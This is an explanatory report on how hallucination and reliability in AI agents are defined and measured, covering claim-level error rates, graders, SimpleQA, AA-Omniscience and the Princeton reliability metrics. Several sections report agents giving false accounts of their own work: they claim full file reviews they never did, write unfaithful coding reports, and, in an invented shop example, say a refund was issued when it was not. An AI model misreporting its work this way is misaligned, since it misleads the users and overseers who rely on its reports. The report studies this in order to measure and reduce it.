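# Measuring hallucination and factual reliability in deployed AI agents

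## What counts as a hallucination by an AI agent, and how it is counted

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting likely next words from patterns in a very large body of writing. Its output is usually fluent whether or not it is true. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the model's sources.

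The meaning of "hallucination" has changed with the technology. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers on automatic summarization then applied it to any detail in a summary that the source document did not support, even if the detail was correct. As language models grew more capable, the term came to cover false statements about the world. With agents, it now also covers a model's mistakes about the web page, database or computer in which it is working.

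### Agents and chatbots

A plain chatbot answers questions using only what its model learned in training. An agent is a language model that works in several steps and can use tools, such as a search engine, a program that runs code, or a company's database. The model writes a plan and then an instruction to a tool, known as a tool call. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model uses that result to choose its next step, and this loop continues until the model writes a final message to the user. The full record of steps, tool calls, tool results and messages on one task is called the trajectory.

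Tools help an agent get facts right because it can look up what a chatbot would have to remember, but they also add places where errors can occur. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* that an error in an intermediate step can spread and build up over later steps, long before the final message, which is often all the user sees. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied agents that edit and run software for developers. They observe that the agent's report often becomes the main account of what it changed, both for the developer and for any other agent that later resumes the work.

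### Four kinds of false statement

In an invented example, a customer asks an online shop's customer-service agent in the European Union to refund a pair of headphones that cost €80. The agent's instructions include the shop's returns policy, and it has one tool that looks up orders and another that issues refunds. It looks up the order and then writes four false statements to the customer: that EU law gives buyers 60 days to withdraw from an online purchase, that the shop's policy covers return postage, that the headphones arrived on March 22, and that the agent has refunded €80 to the customer's card.

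| The agent's statement | What the statement is about | The fact | Where a checker finds the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers have 60 days to withdraw | The world | The legal period is 14 days | The law, outside the conversation |
| The policy covers return postage | A source in the agent's instructions | Under the policy, the customer pays | The policy document |
| The headphones arrived on March 22 | A tool result | The order lookup returned March 12 | The tool result in the trajectory |
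| The agent has refunded €80 | The agent's own actions | The agent never called the refund tool | The tool calls in the trajectory |

The claim about the law is the hardest to check because it is the only one for which the shop doesn't already hold the evidence. An agent can also report its tool's output correctly and still give the customer wrong information. For example, if the courier recorded the delivery date as March 12 but the parcel arrived on March 14, an agent that repeats "March 12" gives the wrong date. This would count as an error in a measure of how often customers receive wrong information, but not as the agent's error in a measure used to improve the agent.

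The false claim about the refund probably does the most damage, because the customer stops asking and the money never comes. False accounts of this kind are common in at least some settings. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review collections of files, for instance in a security audit of a billing service, and compared each agent's final response with the record of its tool calls. The agent left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though the test was lenient and accepted a single distinctive line as proof that a file had been opened. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. In another 27.5%, it didn't mention the gap. Counting only false statements would miss this second group, so Smyth and colleagues classed both false claims and undisclosed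 gaps as "misleading" responses.

They also reserve "hallucination" for statements that conflict with the input or with world knowledge, and call an agent's false account of its own work an "overclaim". The distinction helps in finding causes, but it matters little to the customer waiting for €80, so a definition for deployed agents has reason to include both.

### Definitions that conflict

Researchers also disagree about whether a hallucination has to be false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of tests from Meta, define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or the user's input, whether or not it is true.

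Examples from Bang and colleagues about the Summer Olympics show how their definition of hallucination differs from OpenAI's. A model whose training data end in September 2023 will answer "Tokyo" when a user asks in late 2024 where the latest Games took place. This is a hallucination under OpenAI's definition because it is false: the Paris Games had already taken place. Bang and colleagues consider the answer only out of date, because it agrees with the training data. In the second example, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they were held according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true, but Bang and colleagues count it as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

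One reason to define hallucination by a model's training data and input, rather than by truth, is that these stay fixed, while facts change and people dispute them. But outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data (the *HalluLens* tests use Wikipedia as a stand-in), and an outdated answer doesn't help a customer even if it was once right. For an agent in use, it seems better to check claims about the world against the facts, and to check reports of a document against that document.

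Liu and colleagues argue that anyone who measures hallucination should first state what counts as the truth for the task, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. For example, if a shop's policy file lists a 30-day return period and its website lists 45 days, evaluators have to decide which one governs before they can mark the agent's answer right or wrong.

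Researchers also disagree about whether an action can be a hallucination. Lin and colleagues include "erroneous operations" in reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication. Liu and colleagues exclude a bad action that follows from a correct understanding of the situation, and call it a planning error. An agent that reads an order correctly and then refunds the customer twice might be hallucinating under the broad definition, but would be making a planning error under the narrow one. Hallucinations are easier to count under the narrow definition because a checker can compare a statement with evidence.

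An agent abstains when it declines to give a specific answer, for example by writing "I don't know". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that abstention is not hallucination, because it warns the reader, while a confident falsehood gives no cue to check. They audited papers from five leading conferences with the word "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so in their own work.

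### Counting errors

Accuracy is the share of questions that an agent answers correctly. If an agent answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 wrongly, and abstains on 30, its accuracy is 60%. Its errors make up 10% of all the questions, 14% of those it attempted, and 25% of those it failed to answer correctly. Any of these three error rates could be called the "hallucination rate", so the figure means little without its denominator. Another agent that answers 60 questions correctly and 40 wrongly has the same accuracy but four times as many errors, which is why some scoring rules penalize a wrong answer more than an abstention. Accuracy also does not measure calibration (whether stated confidence matches the actual rate of success) or consistency (whether repeated runs of a task end the same way).

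Most responses from a deployed agent contain several statements, and some can be right while others are wrong. Checkers therefore split a response into claims, each a single statement that someone can verify. The claim-level error rate is the share of all checked claims that are wrong. The response-level error rate is the share of responses that contain at least one wrong claim.

The claim-level and response-level rates can differ widely. Suppose that 100 responses contain 6 claims each, and that 12 of the 600 claims are false. The claim-level rate is 12/600, or 2%. The response-level rate is also 2% if the false claims fill two responses completely, but 12% if each is in a different response. If every claim has an independent 2% probability of being false, the probability that a six-claim response contains at least one false claim is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11.4%, which is near the top of that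 range. With 30 claims per response, that probability rises to 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how long the responses are and how the errors cluster. Some clustering is likely in agents, because a date misread early can corrupt every later statement that relies on it.

Both rates give a misspelled courier's name the same weight as an invented refund. Severity measures how much harm a false claim could do, and a response-level rate should be reported with the minimum severity counted. If 3 of the 12 false claims could cost a customer money, and each is in a different response, the response-level rate for costly errors is 3%.

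### Graders

People can check 600 claims by hand, but they can't do this for every new version of an agent or for a service with millions of conversations. Most large measurements therefore rely on a grader, a language model that checks another model's output against instructions, sources or the web. The evaluator gives the grader the response, the relevant evidence and a set of defined labels, and the grader returns a label, often with an explanation.

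A careful design leaves the grader as little to judge as possible. Smyth and colleagues first used a conventional program to determine from the tool calls which files had reached the agent. They then gave the grader, Claude Opus 4.8, that list of files, the agent's final reply and any report the agent had saved, but not the trajectory. The grader only had to decide whether the text claimed a complete review, admitted a gap or did not mention it.

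The wording of a grader's task has a large effect on its results, so an agent's measured error rate can change even when the agent hasn't. Yang and colleagues built two graders on the same model, GPT-6 Astra, and gave both the same 419 work reports and trajectories. One had only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The other, FaithDetector, also had guidance drawn from the team's catalog of the ways such reports go wrong. Judged against human annotations, the first scored about 80 and FaithDetector 93 on a 100-point measure that balances missed errors against false alarms. Few studies guard against this problem by using more than one grader. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), on papers written by AI research agents, notes that the evidence about unreliable agent reports comes almost entirely from expert review or from a single model acting as judge.

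### Hard cases and ordinary use

Prevalence is how often an error occurs in ordinary use. Many published error rates don't measure prevalence, because developers prefer to test on hard cases. If an agent errs once in a hundred conversations, most of a random test set will contain no errors, so developers can learn far more efficiently from a set of known failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, gives error rates on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI expects these rates to be much higher than the true rates across real users' conversations and tasks after release.

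The refund agent shows why no simple correction can convert an error rate on a test into a prevalence. Suppose the agent handled 100,000 conversations last year and made an error in 1,000 of them, a prevalence of 1%. The shop uses those 1,000 conversations to test a new agent, which makes an error in 400, an error rate of 40%. Across all of last year's conversations, the new agent would have made an error in at least 400, or 0.4%, but the test doesn't cover the other 99,000. If it makes an error in 600 of those, its prevalence is 1%, the same as the old agent's.

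Estimating how often agents make false claims requires a random sample of ordinary use. Yang and colleagues used such a sample and kept it separate from a collection of known errors, which they used to study what false work reports look like. The collection consisted of cases in which a developer had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the fault. Of the 339 false claims they classified, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. That percentage describes the mix of errors that developers caught, and it cannot show how often errors occur because the collection excludes errors that nobody noticed. To estimate frequency, they drew 500 coding sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of developers' conversations with coding agents, and took one report from each session that had one. Of the 435 usable reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, with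 a sampling margin of roughly 4.5 percentage points either way. The estimate applies to coding agents in SWE-chat, and it includes claims that went beyond the agent's evidence but were not proved false.

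## SimpleQA and the case against ranking models by accuracy

OpenAI's SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions, each with one correct answer. A grader marks every response as correct, wrong or not attempted. In 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models on the test. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. Its successor gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%.

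o4-mini ranks first in accuracy by two percentage points, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The order changes if wrong answers lose points. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. A model's score per 100 questions is then its number of correct answers minus L times its number of wrong answers.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | A program that always abstains |
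|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% | 0% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% | 0% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% | 100% |
| Score at L = 0 (accuracy) | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| Score at L = 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| Score at L = 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |

The two models tie when L is 2/49, or about 0.04, so o4-mini should rank first only if a wrong answer does less than about 4% as much harm as a correct answer does good. That seems unlikely when a customer asks a shop about a refund.

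At L = 1, both models score lower than a program that answers "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher than that program only when the penalty L is below 22/26, or about 0.85.

On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted 51 fewer questions per hundred than o4-mini and got only 2 fewer right. If the two models knew the same facts, o4-mini's extra attempts succeeded about 4% of the time. This estimate is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that most of the answers users would lose through abstention are wrong. Developers still have a commercial reason to hesitate to release a model that abstains on half of users' questions, because users may dislike it. Users notice an "I don't know" more readily than a confident error, so a developer that considers only customer satisfaction may prefer the model that guesses more.

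### Why guessing wins

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech argue that ranking models by accuracy helps hallucinations persist. Their article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The proofs are in an earlier preprint, which OpenAI and Georgia Tech researchers released in September 2025.

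Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including an abstention, earns 0. A guess with probability p of being correct therefore earns p points on average. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average whenever p is above zero, so it is a dominant strategy. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

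A model with no information about a person's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of guessing it. If it guessed on 3,650 such questions, it would give about 10 correct answers and 3,640 false ones. A ranking by accuracy would still place it above a model that answered "I don't know" every time.

Right-or-wrong grading is also the norm. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, where automated tests are used to check whether an agent has repaired real software. The exception, WildBench, has a grader score each response from 1 to 10, but under its scoring guide an abstention may still score lower than a passable answer that contains a hallucination. The researchers want to change the existing benchmarks because a developer that compares its models on dozens of benchmarks, only one of which measures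 hallucination, will still tend to pick the model that guesses.

It is harder to say how much this incentive explains. The argument shows what a model optimized for accuracy would do, not how closely developers optimize for accuracy. OpenAI concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. It also released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which scored two points lower on SimpleQA accuracy than its predecessor but made far fewer errors, so at least one developer was willing to accept that tradeoff.

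### Facts that appear only once

The incentive to guess matters more because models are often asked questions they can't answer. The mathematical part of the work explains why. It shows that pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, should produce errors even if every statement in the training data is true.

The proof links how often a language model produces false statements to how well it can tell valid statements from errors. It uses a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. Any language model can be used to sort them, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of sorting mistakes, minus some correction terms.

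Correct spellings are easy to tell from misspellings because spelling follows patterns, but a model can't infer a stranger's birthday from a pattern and must have seen it in training. The proof uses an idea from Alan Turing, who estimated the probability of meeting something new from the share of observations that had occurred exactly once. For example, a naturalist who has seen many species only once should expect to find more. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often.

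The result applies only to models that come straight from pretraining and whose probabilities roughly match the frequencies in their data, so it is narrower than the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a database of answers with a calculator and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. Later training can move a language model some way toward this behavior if its developers have a reason to do so.

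### Putting the penalty in the question

A penalty gives them one. With a penalty of L, an answer that has a probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) points on average. That is more than the zero for abstaining only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). This threshold, t, is the confidence a model needs before it should answer:

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds (t) |
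|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

An evaluator who starts from the threshold can find the penalty with L = t/(1 − t). (The preprint misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.)

India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine deduct marks for wrong answers, and the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues add that the penalty should be written in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. For L = 3, the question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, a correct answer earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.

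A model that is 70% sure of an answer gains 0.4 points on average by answering when the penalty for a wrong answer is L = 1, but loses 0.2 when L = 3. If the question doesn't state the penalty, the model has no way to choose well, and its score depends partly on whether its developer happened to share the evaluator's view of how bad errors are. Including the penalty in the question makes it possible for a single model to be the best at every value of L.

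An open rubric also lets an evaluator give a model the same questions with several different penalties for wrong answers and check whether, as the penalty rises, the model attempts fewer questions and gets a larger share of those right. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. Unlike the usual calibration metrics, it doesn't require the model to state its confidence as a number.

Ideally, L would reflect the harm an error does, but that harm differs between a trivia game and a pharmacy, and Kalai and colleagues accept that the thresholds in a general benchmark may be somewhat arbitrary. A company that deploys an agent is better placed to choose L because it can estimate its own costs. If a correct answer about returns saves a shop €1 of staff time and a wrong one costs it €9 in complaints and lost goodwill, L is 9, and the agent should pass the question to a person unless it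 is more than 90% likely to be right. The shop would still need different penalties for different errors, such as a wrong opening time and an invented refund.

Kalai and colleagues suggest extending the proposal to agents by adding stated confidence targets to SWE-bench. A coding agent would then score better by reporting that it has no working fix than by submitting a fix it has little reason to trust.

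### Four models and a stated penalty

An open rubric helps only if models respond to it. Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models, which were among the most capable available at the time. Their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, gives each model all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under different instructions about abstaining and grades the replies with SimpleQA's own grader instructions. It uses bootstrapping, which recalculates the results on many random resamples of the questions, to check whether a difference could be due to chance.

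The models were overconfident at L = 3 and L = 9, meaning they answered questions on which their chance of being right was too low to justify the stated penalty. These penalties are demanding. At L = 3, a model that attempts 1,000 questions and gets 700 right scores 700 − 900 = −200, which is worse than answering none of them. It would need to get 75% right to break even. A model that followed the rule would do better than break even on average, since each of its attempts would have more than a 75% chance of success.

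Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer does not by itself produce the right amount of caution. Models probably need training on questions with varying penalties before they can use this information well, and developers have little reason to provide that training until benchmarks reward it. The evidence comes from short, trivia-like questions and models that have since been replaced, so current agents may not be overconfident to the same degree.

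A consistency check can catch some guesses without relying on the model's own estimate of its confidence. The evaluator or developer asks the same question several times and keeps the answer only if the replies agree. Kalai and colleagues found disagreement of this kind when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. His birthday is in the autumn, but in three attempts the model gave July 3, June 15 and January 1.

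Ranking models by accuracy penalizes the use of a consistency check, even when the check prevents many errors. Suppose it withholds 100 answers, of which 20 would have been right and 80 wrong. The model gives 20 fewer correct answers, so it drops in the ranking. With a penalty of L points per wrong answer, however, its score rises by 60 points at L = 1 and by 220 at L = 3. The check can still miss popular misconceptions, because a model that has learned one may repeat it every time.

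### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

One prominent public ranking, AA-Omniscience, already penalizes errors. The testing company Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded any that were ambiguous or too easy (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The questions call for short, exact answers that only an expert would be likely to know, such as the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place.

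The model under test has no search or other tools. Its instructions are to give just the answer and to be clear if it doesn't know, because admitting this is better than giving a wrong answer. A grader labels the reply correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The right answer to the coal question is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

Artificial Analysis calculates accuracy and two other figures from these labels. The net score, which it originally called the Omniscience Index, is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, equivalent to a penalty of L = 1. The "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model got wrong, got partly right or abstained on. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer.

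For the two SimpleQA models, the same formula gives 99% (75/76) for o4-mini and 33% (26/78) for gpt-5-thinking-mini. These rates describe the difference between the models far better than their accuracy does.

The first results showed the same pattern among the leading models of late 2025. In the table below, the net scores for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku can be calculated from the other two columns.

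| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |

GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku but had a lower net score. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), only three of the models tested gave more correct than incorrect answers.

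Abstaining is an easy way to improve these figures, so they need careful interpretation. A program that always abstains has a hallucination rate of 0%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that its net score of 0 would have placed it fourth of the 36 models at launch. No real model came close to always abstaining, and the one that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions. The researchers suggest that halving the penalty would help, since a model that answered every question and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0.

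Very small models can also have low hallucination rates. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, at 1%. OpenAI offers a plausible explanation, using a question in Māori as its example. A model with no Māori can answer "I don't know", while one with a little Māori has to estimate whether that is enough to answer correctly. A model's limits can be easier to identify when it has little knowledge, but few people would choose such a model to answer their questions.

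AA-Omniscience also falls short of an open rubric because its instructions rank abstaining above being wrong without specifying by how much. A model that is 60% sure of an answer would maximize its net score by answering, but it would abstain if it read the instructions cautiously. The test therefore measures a mixture of the model's self-knowledge and its guess at the unstated penalty.

### The scores in autumn 2026

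Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had made public, corrected others and added new ones, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort tie for the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third with 8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort is at the high end among leading models, with a hallucination rate of 59% that Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence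 Index*.

A model can have a high hallucination rate even when most of its answers are correct. If Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, it must answer about 12% incorrectly. Those errors are only about 13% of the answers it gives. But they account for 12 of every 21 questions it fails to get right, so its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 has the best balance of right and wrong answers and lacks the right answer less often than its rivals, but when it does lack the right answer, it guesses more often than not.

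Which figure matters depends on the use. Someone who wants as many correct answers as possible, and can check them, would choose Claude Fable 5.2. For an agent that can pass difficult questions to a person, a low hallucination rate may matter more than wide knowledge.

The hallucination rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it had a hallucination rate of 51% on the original questions at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. Accuracy rose only modestly, so most of the improvement in its net score came from declining to guess. This fits the view that developers can train models to abstain, but it doesn't show that penalized rankings prompted them to do so.

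OpenAI's own launch announcement for the same model also gave a "hallucination rate" of 2%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that the figure had been 4.2% earlier that day. OpenAI kept changing it afterward, and said it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its best estimate of the model's performance. Even the earlier 4.2% is far below 51%. The two companies used the same name for the results of different tests, so a buyer would learn nothing by comparing one company's figure for one model with the other company's figure for another.

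Artificial Analysis now also accounts for guessing in its main ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and the "non-hallucination rate" (100% minus the hallucination rate) makes up 5%. By that formula, o4-mini's SimpleQA results would score about 2.5 of the 15 available points and gpt-5-thinking-mini's about 5.5, which correctly ranks gpt-5-thinking-mini higher. A program that always abstained would score 5. The index is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, a penalty inside a ranking that people already watch, but most of it still rewards successful attempts with no extra penalty for confident failures.

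### Hedged answers and missing tools

Grading every answer as right, wrong or abstained leaves out much of how people express doubt. In one example from AA-Omniscience's grader instructions, a model is asked who first proposed a well-known thought experiment in philosophy. It replies that it doesn't know, but names Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet as possibilities. Ginet is correct, yet the grader must mark the question as not attempted, even though the reply would have helped a reader who wanted a name to look up.

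Under this rule, a model could also avoid penalties by putting "I'm not certain, but" before every guess, and a user in a hurry might remember only the guess. Kalai and colleagues recognize that hedging, leaving out doubtful details and asking the user a question can all signal uncertainty, but they limit their analysis to the choice between answering and abstaining. A vaguer answer such as "sometime in autumn" can be honest and informative, but it gets no credit on a test that requires an exact date.

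The lack of tools matters more for agents. An agent with web search could look up many of the answers in AA-Omniscience, since the questions came from published sources, so a model's 59% hallucination rate without search is a poor guide to how often it misinforms people when it can search. Measuring that requires testing the model on real users' prompts with search turned on.

Artificial Analysis replies that an agent has to know something before it can search well. Its example is a question about "MCP", which in context clearly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that doesn't recognize the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and base its answer on the results. Jackson and colleagues add that a model with modest knowledge and a low hallucination rate, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit work with tools because it can tell which questions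 to look up. That is reasonable, but AA-Omniscience doesn't test whether a model that says "I don't know" without tools will search when it has a search engine.

Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that an agent whose search turns up nothing faces the same choice as a model without tools, and right-or-wrong grading still favors a guess. Search also doesn't help with mistakes that aren't caused by missing facts. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, though the correct answer is 1.

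A fair test of a deployed agent would also have to give credit for looking up the answer, which is better than guessing or abstaining. When the shop's customer-service agent is unsure of a delivery date, it should call the order lookup, but AA-Omniscience has no way to reward that.

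## The Princeton study of agent reliability

AA-Omniscience tests how models answer questions without tools. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tested agents that use tools, and ran every task several times to see whether the results repeated. They argue that an average success rate hides most of what a company needs to know before it lets an agent act alone.

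The Princeton team looked at how engineers define reliability for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and other systems whose failures can kill people, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails or a customer words a request differently. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm this could do. It includes only the consequences of failing at legitimate tasks, not deliberate attacks.

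The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The version of GAIA they used has 165 questions, each with one short correct answer. Most people can answer them, but doing so takes several steps, such as browsing the web, reading a spreadsheet or running code. In tau-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer. It looks up and changes bookings in a database while following a written policy, and it succeeds if the database ends in the correct state.

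### Two agents with 60% accuracy

Suppose two agents each attempt the same ten tasks five times. The steady agent always solves the same six tasks and fails the other four. The erratic agent solves each task three times out of five. Both succeed in 30 of 50 attempts, so both have an accuracy of 60%.

Outcome consistency distinguishes the two agents. If p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)², and its outcome consistency is the average over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The steady agent's outcome consistency is 1, and the erratic agent's is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

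A shop could find the steady agent's four weak tasks in testing and give them to its staff. It can't do this with the erratic agent, which may fail at any task. If the erratic agent's runs are independent, it has a 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%, chance of solving a given task five times in a row.

The tau-bench paper introduced a related metric, pass^k, which estimates the probability that an agent solves a task in all of k attempts. *WRIT* (2026), a paper on training customer-service agents, gives the formula for a task with c successes in n runs: the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. The erratic agent's pass^2 is therefore 3/10, or 30%. Its pass^5 is 0, because it did not succeed in all five runs. The 7.8% is the pass^5 that a much longer series of independent runs would show.

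Another common metric, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. The erratic agent scores about 99% at k = 5, against 60% for the steady agent. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can run five attempts through automatic tests and keep the one that works, but not to a customer who has already received the wrong refund.

Real agents fall between these extremes. On Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, that model has an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795, much closer to the steady agent. (The figures fit three runs per task, not the five that the paper describes, with mixed results on 6 of 26 tasks.)

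In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with newer models. They tested 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If its failures had been spread evenly over the tasks, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them every time. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of runs and solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% every time. Its success rate is 15 points lower than Claude Opus 5's, but a company could safely leave it less than a quarter as many tasks.

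### The twelve metrics

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics in the Princeton study. All run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by distribution | Whether runs contain the same mix of actions |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by sequence | Whether runs contain the same actions in the same order |
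| Consistency | Resources | How little cost, time and tool use vary between runs |
| Robustness | Fault | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | How much accuracy survives when data formats and field names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | How much accuracy survives when the user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual rate of success |
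| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close each stated confidence is to the outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when the agent does break a rule |

The robustness metrics are ratios. If rewording the requests lowers an agent's accuracy from 60% to 48%, its prompt robustness is 48/60, or 0.8. Trajectory consistency matters mainly to people who audit an agent's work, because a process that changes every time is harder to review.

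### Scoring stated confidence

The three predictability metrics need a confidence figure for every task, so after each one the researchers asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how sure it was that its work was correct. Many of the more sophisticated methods use a model's internal probabilities, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually can't see.

To calculate the calibration error, an evaluator sorts the tasks into groups with similar stated confidence. In each group, the evaluator takes the gap between the average confidence and the actual success rate, and then averages these gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

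calibration error = sum over groups of (tasks in group ÷ all tasks) × |success rate − average confidence|

The study's calibration score is 1 minus this error. An agent that reports 90% confidence on tasks where it succeeds 60% of the time has an error of 0.3 and a score of 0.7.

Discrimination uses a measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It pairs every success with every failure:

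AUROC = pairs in which the success has the higher confidence ÷ all pairs

A tie counts as half by the usual convention. An agent whose confidence is unrelated to whether it is right scores about 0.5, and one that is always more confident when it is right than when it is wrong scores 1.

The Brier score is the average of (c − y)² over all tasks, where c is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is normally better, but the study subtracts the score from 1 so that higher is better, as with the other metrics. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

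The table applies the three metrics to an agent that succeeds on 6 of 10 tasks and reports its confidence in four different ways.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | AUROC | Brier score, subtracted from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 90% on every task | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 30% on successes, 10% on failures | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 95% on successes, 5% on failures | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

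An agent that succeeds in 60% of cases and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a shop can't use that figure to decide which cases to check. If an agent instead reports 30% when it succeeds and 10% when it fails, it is badly calibrated, but the shop can catch every failure by checking the cases below 20%.

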